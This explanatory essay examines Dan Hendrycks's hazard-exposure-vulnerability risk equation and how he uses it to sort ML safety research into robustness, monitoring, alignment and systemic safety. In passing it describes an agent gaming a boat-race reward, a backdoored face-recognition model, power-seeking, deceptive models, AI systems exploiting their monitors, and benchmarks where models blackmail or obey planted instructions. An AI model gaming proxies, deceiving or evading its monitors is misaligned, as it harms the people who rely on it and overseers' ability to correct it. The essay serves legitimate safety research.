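# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: Dan Hendrycks's way of sorting machine learning safety research

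## Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners commonly break risk down into three factors. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a river that floods. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are in its path, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors applied this breakdown to the safety of machine learning (ML), in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. They sketched it in a footnote to a 2021 research agenda and set it out more fully in 2022, and Hendrycks included it in a 2024 textbook. They use it to describe how an AI system might do damage and to sort safety research (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, in their terms) by the factor that each kind of work reduces.

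Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Some hazards are inherent: the system itself poses them, as toxic materials do in a chemical plant. Others are systemic and come from the organisation or society around the system, for instance from managers who neglect safety. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems meet a hazard, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to its damaging effects. The risks that most concern the two authors are existential risks, or x-risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Nothing in the definitions of the three factors depends on that scale, though, and the first illustrations are everyday ones. The authors combine the factors in what they call a "notional" equation, in which "hazard" stands for how severe and how prevalent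 the hazard is:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The main example is a chemical plant that might leak. The owners can lower the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, so that a leak does less harm wherever it spreads. They can lower exposure by building the plant far from populated areas, which leaves the chemicals as toxic as before but puts fewer people in their path. They can lower vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The chemicals and the number of people near them stay the same, but a worker caught in a leak is hurt less. Distance protects the town while clothing protects the workers, so exposure and vulnerability are only meaningful for a specified group of people.

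Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the three factors to driving and data security. A driver can slow down (hazard), choose safer roads (exposure) or wear a seatbelt (vulnerability). A company that fears a leak through an outside vendor can hire vendors it trusts more (hazard), keep them out of the rooms where it stores data (exposure) or encrypt the data so that a thief cannot read it (vulnerability). Someone who can do nothing about one factor can still work on the other two.

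### Origins in disaster planning

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, calls a later version of the formula the "Disaster Risk Equation", and the name fits its history. In July 1979 UNDRO, the United Nations office for disaster relief, brought scientists, engineers and planners to Geneva for four days, partly to agree on what their terms meant. They had reason to, because earlier UNDRO studies had used "vulnerability" to mean disaster risk, while an earthquake specialist at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, had used it for one factor in risk, to be multiplied by seismic hazard and by the value of what could be lost.

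UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* (1980) proposed a common set of terms. "Natural hazard" meant the probability that a potentially damaging event occurs in a given area within a given period. "Vulnerability" meant the degree of loss from an event of a given magnitude, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). "Elements at risk" meant the people, buildings, services and economic activity in the area. Hazard and vulnerability together gave the "specific risk". Multiplying this by the elements at risk gave the risk, defined as the expected loss of life, injury, damage and disruption.

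This was multiplication in the ordinary sense. Take a stretch of floodplain with a 1 per cent chance of a serious flood each year, and houses worth $10 million, of which such a flood would destroy three-tenths. The hazard is 0.01, the vulnerability is 0.3, and the expected loss is $30,000 a year. Real floods come in many sizes, so an annex to the report replaces the single product with an integral over magnitudes:

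Specific risk = ∫ d(x) p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of an event of magnitude x, and d(x) is the share of value that an event of that size destroys. Even this is a simplification, since it ignores random variation in building strength. The experts also conceded that data on vulnerability were scarcer and less reliable than data on hazards.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) says its assessments first adopted an explicit risk framing in a 2012 special report on extreme events and disasters. By then, the term "exposure" had replaced "elements at risk". In *Determinants of Risk*, a chapter of that report, Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) define exposure as the inventory of elements in an area where hazard events may occur, and stress that people often confuse it with vulnerability. A household on a floodplain that can afford to adapt its building and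 its habits is exposed but not vulnerable. Vulnerability also depends on the hazard, so a population may be vulnerable to hurricanes but not to landslides. The intensity of an event and exposure to it explain more of the loss when events are rare and very intense, while vulnerability matters more when they are milder and more frequent.

By 2012, disaster researchers were taking the multiplication less literally. Cardona and colleagues report that they see risk as "the product of the interaction" of a damaging event and vulnerable conditions, where "product" means something closer to "outcome". The definition of hazard had also come to depend on exposure. In the opening chapter of the same special report, the IPCC's *Climate Change*, a physical event is a hazard only where there are people, or resources they depend on, for it to harm. Hendrycks keeps hazard and exposure separate in the textbook,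 where a shark is a hazard even when nobody is in the water, though it then poses no risk.

The IPCC has since widened its concept of risk to include human responses to climate change. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) kept the three factors for the impacts of climate change, where risk comes from "dynamic interactions" among factors that are each uncertain and may change over time. The paper also applies the word "risk" to responses, such as a climate policy that fails in its aim or damages some other social goal. It advises IPCC authors that the three-factor concept "does not generally apply" to these risks, because the climate may play no direct part in the harm, as when an investment in a new technology goes wrong.

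The second addition keeps the three factors but makes them less fixed. In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC put new emphasis on how responses raise or lower hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Cardona and colleagues had already described how dikes keep the water out for now but also encourage people to settle behind them, which may increase the risk in the long run.

### What the "notional" equation leaves open

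Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted the loose form of the equation. They write that "×" "merely indicates interaction", meaning that how much one factor matters depends on the others. For example, protective clothing helps much more in a plant full of toxic gas than in one that packs table salt. The equation has no units and no 0-to-1 scale like UNDRO's, so it does not imply that halving exposure halves the risk.

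The textbook version is just as informal, but Hendrycks draws more conclusions from it. He says that raising any factor raises the risk, lowering any factor lowers it, and bringing one factor to zero brings the risk from that hazard to zero, however large the others are. The claim about zero is true of multiplication, but many things interact without having this property, so the 2022 explanation of "×" does not by itself justify the claim.

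Each use of the equation covers a single hazard. To get from there to an overall figure, Hendrycks and Mazeika weight the risk from each hazard by that hazard's probability, which gives an expected risk. Written out, it is:

Expected risk = Σ P(hazard) × (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability), summed over all hazards

In an invented example, a plant has a 10 per cent chance of a leak with a combined score of 20 on the three factors, and a 1 per cent chance of an explosion with a score of 500. The leak adds 2 to the total risk and the explosion adds 5, so an unlikely catastrophe can count for more than a likelier but milder accident. Calculating the sum requires numbers, which the equation does not supply because it is only notional. Because "hazard" already includes prevalence, weighting by probability also counts the same thing twice if prevalence means how often the danger occurs. One can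 avoid this by taking the probability to be the chance that the hazard exists at all, and the prevalence to be how widespread it is if it does, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not state this rule.

### The two-factor form

Most people who have met a formula for risk will have met a shorter one, and it is the one Hendrycks gives first in the textbook:

Risk(hazard) = P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

In what Hendrycks calls the classic formulation, the risk from a hazard depends on its probability and its severity, and a system's total risk is the sum over all its hazards. A volcano that is likely to erupt in an uninhabited region poses little risk because the severity is low, and a dormant volcano near a city poses little risk because the probability is low. For AI, severity corresponds roughly to what a system could do, and probability to what it is inclined to do. If a model were shown to be capable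 of seizing control of critical infrastructure, we would know that the consequences could be catastrophic, but we would still need to know how likely it is to try.

The short form is enough for comparing risks, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about one, because it puts everything about the potential victims into "severity". The volcano in the empty region has a low severity only because nobody lives there, which is a fact about exposure in the longer equation. In Hendrycks's example of a virus, people may be unable to change how virulent it is, but they can lower their exposure by wearing masks and avoiding crowds, or their vulnerability by getting vaccinated. A review question in the textbook's web edition uses icy roads, where the two-factor answer is the probability of a crash times its severity, while the three-factor answer is to grit the road, drive only when the trip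 is essential, and wear a seatbelt.

### Definitions that shift between texts

Hendrycks and his co-authors have used more than one version of the longer equation. The earliest, in the appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), multiplies a hazard's prevalence by the amount of exposure and by the hazard's "deleterious effect". Vulnerability is not a term in that product, but it appears in the paper's example, in which a wet floor is riskier for the elderly than for young adults because the elderly are physically more vulnerable. "Deleterious effect" therefore has to cover the person's vulnerability as well as the hardness of the floor.

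In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika separated severity from susceptibility. They put severity with prevalence under "hazard" and made susceptibility the third factor, which they called vulnerability. Hendrycks's textbook has four terms (probability, severity, exposure and vulnerability) and groups them in two ways. In the first, probability and severity describe the hazard and together make up its "intrinsic hazard level", while exposure and vulnerability mostly describe those at risk. In the second, probability and exposure determine how likely an accident is, and severity and vulnerability determine how bad it will be.

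| Version | The danger | Contact with it | The harm to those it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDRO (1980) | Probability of a damaging event | Elements at risk | Vulnerability, as the share lost |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Prevalence | Exposure | Deleterious effect |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) | Severity and prevalence | Exposure | Vulnerability, as susceptibility |
| Hendrycks's textbook (2024) | Probability and severity | Exposure | Vulnerability, as susceptibility |

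The 2021 footnote is the closest of the three to UNDRO's original, which also defined vulnerability as the loss from an event of a given size. That loss depends on the force of the event as well as the weakness of the building. The later versions suit ML research better because they allow for both work that makes a model itself less dangerous and work that makes people or systems better able to withstand it.

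Some of the shifts change which factor a remedy addresses. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues suggested drying a wet floor with a fan and counted this as systemic safety, which reduces hazards in the surroundings. In the textbook, Hendrycks treats the length of time the floor stays slippery as part of exposure, so the same fan would lower exposure instead. The textbook also uses "probability" more narrowly, to mean the chance that a person slips given that they are already walking across the floor, not the chance that the floor is wet. These differences matter little for listing precautions, since the fan helps in either case, but they matter more for assigning each line of research to a single factor.

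## How four kinds of safety research map onto the three factors

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that alignment lowers the hazard, monitoring lowers exposure to it, and robustness lowers vulnerability. Systemic safety can lower all three in the organisations and societies around a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no real system reaches zero risk, because there will always be adversaries, rare events and dangers nobody thought of. If a model may still be dangerous after researchers have done their best, other people need ways to detect the danger in time and limit the damage.

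Hendrycks and colleagues first sketched this mapping in the wet-floor footnote of their 2021 research agenda. In that example, the fan stands for systemic safety, and warning signs illustrate monitoring, provided that people heed them. The sturdiness of young adults corresponds to robustness. Nothing in the example corresponds to alignment. The closest equivalent would be laying a less slippery floor in the first place, since the footnote describes alignment as making systems "inherently less hazardous".

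### What each area does

Robustness research helps ML systems withstand hazards they cannot avoid. A self-driving car has to read stop signs, which may be tilted, half hidden, printed on shirts, or held upside down by a traffic officer who wants drivers to ignore them. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even petabytes of driving data had not made cars reliable in such cases. Engineers can train the model on rare and simulated situations so that fewer odd signs lead to a crash. This reduces the car's vulnerability to odd signs but not its exposure to them.

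Attackers are harder to withstand than odd signs because they look for weak points. A malware detector may be a neural network, and an attacker can alter a malicious file until the detector fails to flag it. Much of the research on such attacks assumes the attacker can change an input only slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this too narrow, because malware can evade a detector without resembling any harmless program. They want defences that also hold against conspicuous attacks and kinds of attack the defenders have never seen.

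Monitoring research helps people find hazards in and around a model. Suppose a face-recognition system controls the door to a building, and an adversary has tampered with its training data to give it a backdoor. The system admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery but otherwise works normally. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to wear that piece. A tool that finds the backdoor leaves the model as dangerous as before, but exposure falls if the owners act on the discovery by no longer using the model to control the door.

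Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their running example of monitoring. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike any seen before. It lowers the operators' exposure by warning them of new ways the system might fail, and it may catch odd behaviour before the system enters a more dangerous state. It can also trigger a fail-safe automatically when the model is operating in unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors that miss few anomalies and rarely raise false alarms, because people who hear constant alarms stop paying attention to them.

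In the 2022 scheme, alignment research makes dangerous tendencies in the model itself, such as power-seeking, rarer or less severe. Power helps with almost any goal, so an agent with many goals to achieve has a reason to acquire it, and a powerful agent with bad goals could be impossible to stop. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that other models could estimate how much power a task requires, and that developers could penalise an agent for seeking more. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hendrycks (2023) supports alignment research as well as monitoring because if "some of your control techniques fail, it still is ultimately safe".

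The 2022 paper also applies these labels to existing research. Hendrycks and Mazeika list "vulnerability reduction" as a direct effect of adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging small changes to its inputs that an attacker can find. They credit the Jiminy Cricket project with reducing inherent hazards. Its researchers marked actions in 25 text adventure games as moral or immoral and developed a method for making game-playing agents behave less immorally.

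Hendrycks and colleagues define systemic safety, unlike the other areas, by where the hazard arises. A well-behaved model can still do harm if hackers take control of it or if the people in charge of it make a rash decision. They compare this with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, which worked reliably but nearly caused a catastrophe through misunderstanding and political turmoil. They propose using ML to forecast events for political leaders and to strengthen computer security.

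Research on computer security can affect all three factors. Software that patches insecure code makes a computer less vulnerable to intruders. Software that spots intruders early limits how much they can reach, which lowers exposure. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that good defences make cyberattacks less attractive, so fewer people attempt them, which reduces the hazard.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose that a company gives an AI model 1,000,000 tasks, and that in 1,000 of them the model attempts something harmful. Monitoring stops most of these attempts, but 20 per cent get past it. The systems that the model acts on withstand half of those, and each of the rest costs $1,000:

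1,000 attempts × 20% × 50% × $1,000 = $100,000

The number of attempts and the cost of each are part of the hazard, the 20 per cent is the exposure, and the 50 per cent is the vulnerability. Halving any one of these numbers halves the loss.

| Change | Harmful attempts | Get past monitoring | Do damage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Alignment halves the attempts | 500 | 100 | 50 | $50,000 |
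| Monitoring misses 10%, not 20% | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | $50,000 |
| Robustness lets 25% do damage, not 50% | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | $50,000 |
| All three changes | 500 | 50 | 12.5 on average | $12,500 |

Systemic safety could reduce any of the three factors. If the company hired more reviewers and tightened its computer security, and each factor fell by a tenth as a result, the loss would drop to $72,900. This assumes that changing one factor doesn't affect the others, which the paper's "notional" equation doesn't establish.

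It also assumes that every alarm leads somebody to stop the action. If the monitoring software flags 80 per cent of harmful attempts but the staff ignore half its warnings, only 400 attempts are stopped in time. The other 600 go ahead, 300 of them do damage, and the loss triples to $300,000, even though the software is as accurate as before.

In the papers, robustness usually means a model's ability to withstand attackers and strange events, but in this example the model is the source of danger and robustness belongs to whatever it might damage. The fifth post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, which Hendrycks co-wrote, explicitly separates alignment, which concerns hazards that arise when a model pursues the wrong goals, from robustness, which concerns hazards "from sources other than the model itself". On that reading, the two areas deal with different hazards and would not appear in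 the same product of the three factors.

Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that developers may use one AI system to judge or monitor another, which can then exploit the judge's mistakes. The misbehaving system is the hazard and the judge is the vulnerable one, so making the judge more robust lowers the risk from the other system's bad goals. The equation can therefore cover both work on dangerous systems and work on vulnerable ones, as long as one specifies which system is which.

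Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on all four areas at once. They illustrate this with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safety measure is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. They give a reason for each slice. A model with bad goals may be unsafe without any outside interference. A model with good goals may still go wrong in a situation unlike its training, or attackers may compromise the software it runs on. People also need to watch for misuse, and for abilities that nobody expected the model to have. They call the picture "highly simplified", but it supports the modest and plausible claim that success in one area does not make the others unnecessary.

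### How the scheme changed

Hendrycks and colleagues posted five versions of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* between September 2021 and June 2022, and the labels changed. At first they called the fourth area "External Safety" and described alignment as "steering ML systems". In the summary they posted with the last version, they call the fourth area "Systemic Safety" and describe alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards", but the abstract inside the paper still has "steering".

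The new wording fits the risk equation better because "reducing inherent hazards" names a result that corresponds to a factor, while "steering" names something researchers do to a model. "Inherent" and "systemic" are also paired terms in the safety engineering vocabulary that Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted in the same month. But the new wording also broadens the definition of alignment. The chapter on alignment covers how to specify objectives, how to pursue them and how they go wrong. A model can be inherently hazardous for other reasons, such as knowing how to build a bomb.

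The 2022 paper moved the matching from a footnote to the main text and applied it openly to existential risk. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks said that the 2021 agenda had kept that subject implicit "to prevent needless dismissiveness" and had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to keep from alienating readers. Hendrycks would have liked to discuss at length how anomaly detection could protect against engineered microbes and deceptive ML systems.

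Hendrycks and Mazeika also extended the equation by dividing the product by the "ability to cope" with an accident or recover from it. They warn that losing control of a powerful AI system may reduce this ability to zero, which would leave the risk with no upper limit. None of the four areas corresponds to this term. The term also appears in *summary of ml safety course*, a participant's notes on the ML Safety course, which explain the factors using flu as an example. The notes match alignment, monitoring and robustness to the factors as the 2022 paper does, and describe systemic safety as reducing risks generally.

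In the FAR.AI talk (page dated 26 February 2023), Hendrycks repeated this matching and presented it as an alternative to looking for one "airtight silver bullet". The textbook's changed definitions fit the matching less well. Under them, the fan is a way to lower exposure, which the scheme assigns to monitoring, but a fan does not detect anything.

### Problems that fit more than one area

Some research problems are hard to assign to a single category, and Hendrycks's own lists classify honesty in different ways. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues put it under monitoring, reasoning that people can supervise a model better if it asserts only what it believes. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika put it under alignment, as did the ML Safety website and Hendrycks's talk. Both choices are reasonable. A model that does not deceive people is less hazardous and easier to monitor, because people can ask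 it about its plans.

Sorting by factor would also split the research on honesty in two. Some of it trains models not to lie, which lowers the hazard. Other work examines a model's internal workings for signs that its statements differ from what it holds to be true, which lowers exposure if someone acts on the finding. The 2021 agenda comes close to making this split, since its chapter on alignment also suggests that research on controlling the text a chatbot generates could make chatbots more honest.

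Research on hidden abilities has a similar overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues put the search for dangerous abilities under monitoring, but in the same passage they ask for ways to make a model forget an ability once someone has found it. They also want researchers to remove backdoors from models as well as detect them. Making a model forget an ability and removing a backdoor both eliminate a danger from the model, which is alignment under the later definition.

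Proxy gaming is the hardest case to classify. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a system games it by scoring well without doing what they want. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats instead of finishing the race. Hendrycks and colleagues list this as an alignment problem, since the agent is pursuing a bad goal. Yet they write that advances in robustness and monitoring "are key to mitigating proxy gaming".

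They reason that the proxy is often a neural network trained to predict what people would approve of. An agent trained to get high scores from it will tend to find its mistakes, much as an attacker finds inputs that fool a malware detector. Making the proxy more robust leaves fewer mistakes to exploit. Monitoring helps by flagging strange behaviour so that people can stop the agent.

By 2023 Hendrycks was introducing proxy gaming under robustness and returning to it under monitoring. The talk describes an experiment, from a paper by John Schulman and others, that lets researchers measure the problem. They start with a "gold standard" model that stands in for what people want, and use its judgements to train a weaker proxy. They then train an AI system to score well on the proxy, and score its behaviour with both models. At first both scores improve. If the proxy score keeps rising after the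 gold standard score has stopped, the system is gaming the proxy. Researchers could use this set-up to test either a sturdier proxy (robustness) or a better warning system (monitoring).

One can defend the scheme by treating the areas as different ways to reduce the same hazard, and not as boxes for problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the equation applies to "a given hazard", and they go through eight speculative hazards from advanced AI, naming the research that might help with each. Grouped by area, their suggestions look like this:

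| Hazard | Robustness | Monitoring | Alignment | Systemic safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used for weapons | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| People becoming dependent on machines | | | ✓ | |
| Persuasion and misinformation that weaken public reasoning | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Flawed proxies | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| One group's values becoming permanent | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unexpected new abilities | | ✓ | | |
| Deception | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
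| Power-seeking | | | ✓ | ✓ |

Most of the hazards have more than one kind of remedy, as a layered defence requires, but none has all four, and robustness appears only once. The list is probably incomplete, since Hendrycks and Mazeika say elsewhere that monitoring systems must be robust to adversaries, which would add robustness to the row for deception. Even so, some hazards have fewer layers of defence than the Swiss cheese model suggests. For unexpected new abilities, the only remedy they name is detection.

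Hendrycks and colleagues call the four problems "interconnected and interdependent" and point out that anomaly detection helps to catch proxy gaming, expose suspicious activity on a network and trigger fail-safes. Overlap can be useful, because work that lowers two factors is more useful than work that lowers one. But a project's label is a poor guide to everything the project does, so to know how it reduces risk, one has to trace its effects on each factor.

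Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest another way to group much of the field. AI security helps models cope with adversaries, transparency helps people understand models, and machine ethics aims to build systems that behave ethically. These categories are closer to the subjects researchers study, and they resemble narrower versions of robustness, monitoring and alignment. They leave out the work on institutions that falls under systemic safety. Honesty research spans two of them, because reading a model's beliefs from its internal workings would count as transparency and training it not to lie would count as machine ethics.

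## Using the factors to judge which research matters most

Sorting research by factor shows how a project might lower risk, but not which project to choose. For that, Hendrycks and Mazeika use three further criteria. Importance is how much risk substantial progress on a problem would remove. Neglectedness is how underexplored the problem is. Tractability is how much progress additional resources would probably bring. One more researcher adds little to an important problem if many people already work on it, or if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

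Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest signs that a problem is important, neglected or tractable. A problem is more important if it is relevant to many of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It is more likely to be neglected if it matters mainly in the far future, needs skills that few ML researchers have, or doesn't seem respectable. It is more likely to be tractable if it has a benchmark (a standard test that gives each model a score) and scores are improving.

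Hendrycks and Mazeika rate the importance of each problem with one to three dots, for informal reasons that Hendrycks gives in the fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* post. Anomaly detection, for example, gets three dots because it "cross-cuts many relevant problems". The post mentions the risk equation only among the motivations for two of the problems, and no rating depends on it. In principle, the equation could be used to rate importance by estimating the three factors before and after a research success and calculating how much the risk fell. In the earlier example of a company with a million tasks, halving any one factor saved $50,000, so the three kinds of research would be equally important.

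### The 2022 ratings

The table below shows the dot ratings as numbers, with 3 as the highest. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the ratings rough estimates that will probably change.

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstanding attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty (models that convey how sure they are) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
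| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Trojans (hidden backdoors) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for computer security | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | ML to improve leaders' judgement | 2 | 3 | 2 |
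| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the 12 problems get the top mark for importance and eight get a 2 for tractability, so neither factor separates them much. Most of the variation is in neglectedness, which closely follows the four areas. All seven problems in alignment and systemic safety get a 3, while none in robustness or monitoring does. Ranking research by this table therefore favours alignment and systemic safety, mainly because few people were working on them in 2022.

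The paper has no rule for combining the columns. Multiplying them gives honest AI, power aversion, moral decision-making and computer security 18 points each, the highest score. Computer security ties with the other three despite a lower score for importance because it is the only problem with a 3 for tractability. In the post, Hendrycks declines to name one problem as the most important, "for reasons of diversification".

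Neglectedness is also the rating that goes out of date fastest. In 2022, Hendrycks knew of only "a handful of people" working on power aversion, and of little earlier research beyond studies of why systems might seek power or resist shutdown. In May 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks of how AI agents behave, several of which had recorded models misbehaving on their own initiative. Two months later, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported on whether 40 models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Testing for such behaviour is easier than training a model to be averse to power, but the problem now gets far more attention than it did in 2022.

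Research on attacks was already crowded in 2022, and much of it has changed direction since. Hendrycks's post recommended studying attacks on image classifiers because attacks on text models were weaker. Two of the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in material it reads while working. A single score for "withstanding attacks" cannot show that one part of a field is crowded while another has barely begun.

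A reader of the post raised a similar difficulty about cooperative AI, which aims to help AI systems cooperate with people and with each other. The reader questioned its top mark for neglectedness, since Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. The post partly answers this by warning that some research strategies would merely make agents better at playing games, and by favouring work that gives them a built-in disposition to cooperate. The top mark is defensible only for this much narrower subject.

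Hendrycks also lists objections to each problem, without endorsing them all. One is that anomaly detection is useless if the alarm sounds only once a rogue model is virtually unstoppable. Another is that transparency research has received tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and has nothing solid to show for it. He answers only a few, including the claim that more intelligent models will spot anomalies easily. He replies that even a superintelligence might not catch every rare event or new method of attack as soon as it begins.

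The objection to power aversion shows that the ratings leave out whether anyone would adopt a solution. Armies and companies may not want a system that limits its own power, however well the technique works. The post bases its tractability rating on the state of the technical research, so a problem can be rated tractable even if solving it would reduce no risk because nobody would use the solution.

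### Risks from which nobody recovers

Hendrycks and Mazeika treat existential risks as different in kind from others, and their extended equation reflects this:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Suppose that a chemical leak scores 20 on the three factors together, an explosion scores 500, and the town's ability to cope with either is 10. The risks are then 2 and 50. If the ability to cope falls to 0.1, they rise to 200 and 5,000. As it approaches zero both grow without limit, which is why Hendrycks and Mazeika call the risk of a permanent catastrophe "limitlessly great". (Strictly, division by zero has no answer.)

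This puts every existential risk above every recoverable one, but it also makes all existential risks tie. The explosion is no longer 25 times worse than the leak, because both risks are infinite. Research that halves an infinite risk leaves it infinite, so importance, defined as the amount of risk removed, cannot be calculated for any problem in the table. If the ability to cope is tiny but not zero, and the same for both risks, the ratio is still 25 to 1, but only because the new term cancels out. Ranking existential risks therefore requires the original three factors or probabilities.

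The paper offers a way to work with probabilities, called "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99 per cent of the time has four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. For most systems, people can accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level is high enough for existential risks, because civilisation could not recover from even one failure.

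They add that further nines remain valuable. If an existential catastrophe has a constant 1 per cent chance each year, civilisation lasts 100 years on average. One more nine lowers the chance to 0.1 per cent and raises the average to 1,000 years, and another raises it to 10,000. Each nine therefore adds more years than the one before, although it removes less annual risk (0.9 percentage points for the first and only 0.09 for the next). The argument thus depends on how much one values the distant future. They acknowledge that it is also simplified, because it assumes that the risk stays constant and the improvement lasts.

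Nines also suit a layered defence, because the total is the sum of the nines from each layer. If each of three defences stops 90 per cent of the failures that reach it, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Each defence contributes one nine, for a total of three. In the company example, monitoring let through 20 per cent of harmful attempts and robust systems let through half of those, leaving 10 per cent. The total is one nine, with about 0.7 from monitoring and 0.3 from robustness.

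The sum is only right if each defence stops 90 per cent of what the others miss. If all three miss the same attacks, together they provide only one nine. Nines can rank projects that address the same existential risk, which the extended equation cannot do. But someone still has to estimate p, with no record of past existential catastrophes to base the estimate on.

### The x-risk sheet

The ratings apply to whole problems. For individual papers, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the "x-risk sheet", a 15-item questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own work. Seven items require written answers, for instance about which hazards or vulnerabilities the work affects and how it might make dangers arrive sooner. The other eight are boxes to tick for possible weaknesses, such as fragile results or heavy reliance on human supervision.

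One completed example covers the paper that established adversarial training. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the method could eventually make proxies for human values harder to game. They concede that the paper deals only with small changes to an input, as measured by one kind of mathematical distance, and that this measure may be irrelevant to proxies.

They tick two boxes on the sheet, the first because they consider it implausible that any practical system could greatly outperform humans at the task. This suggests to them that a future human-level AI might solve the problem anyway. They tick the second because they expect competitive pressure to work against adversarial training, which makes training more expensive and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Elsewhere on the sheet, they count the loss of accuracy in the paper's favor, as evidence that the work does not make AI more capable.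 The loss also helps explain why most real-world image classifiers don't use adversarial training.

The sheet produces no score, so it cannot rank papers. It also relies on authors to be candid about their own work. In their sheet for Jiminy Cricket, the text-game project they co-wrote, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that they contributed to general capabilities research by modifying a popular software library so that a language model would generate text faster. They judge the effect marginal because other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

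### Safety gains that come from capability

Six of the 15 items concern what Hendrycks and Mazeika call capabilities externalities, which are gains in a model's general abilities that come as a side effect of safety research. One of their examples is truthfulness, which a developer can improve by making a model more honest, better calibrated (so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right) or more accurate. Extra accuracy is extra capability. A more capable model may have fewer accidents, but it can do more damage if criminals use it or if it pursues a bad goal. If harmful incidents halve while the damage from each one triples, the risk rises by half, even though a test that counts incidents shows an improvement.

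Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to report both a safety score and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The best result is a higher safety score with no change in ability. They show that although more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, some methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy.

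They also answer three objections:

- Some researchers say that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of problems are ready for work now, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway.
- Others say that a team with good motives must stay ahead of its rivals. The authors doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead, and think the money might do more good in safety research.
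- A third worry is that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to release models sooner. The authors accept this as a future danger, but note that many companies in 2022 did not even have a safety research team.

The reply to the first objection is an argument from neglectedness, applied this time to capabilities research, which is anything but neglected.

### Testing the benchmarks

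Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested in *Safetywashing* (2024) how far common safety benchmarks simply measure capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then combined each model's scores into one "capabilities score" using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the scores.

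They then adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, ranked the models by capability and by each benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. As a rough guide to what counts as high, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The team called anything below 40 per cent low.

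| Subject | High correlation | Low or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | |
| Supervising stronger models | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | |
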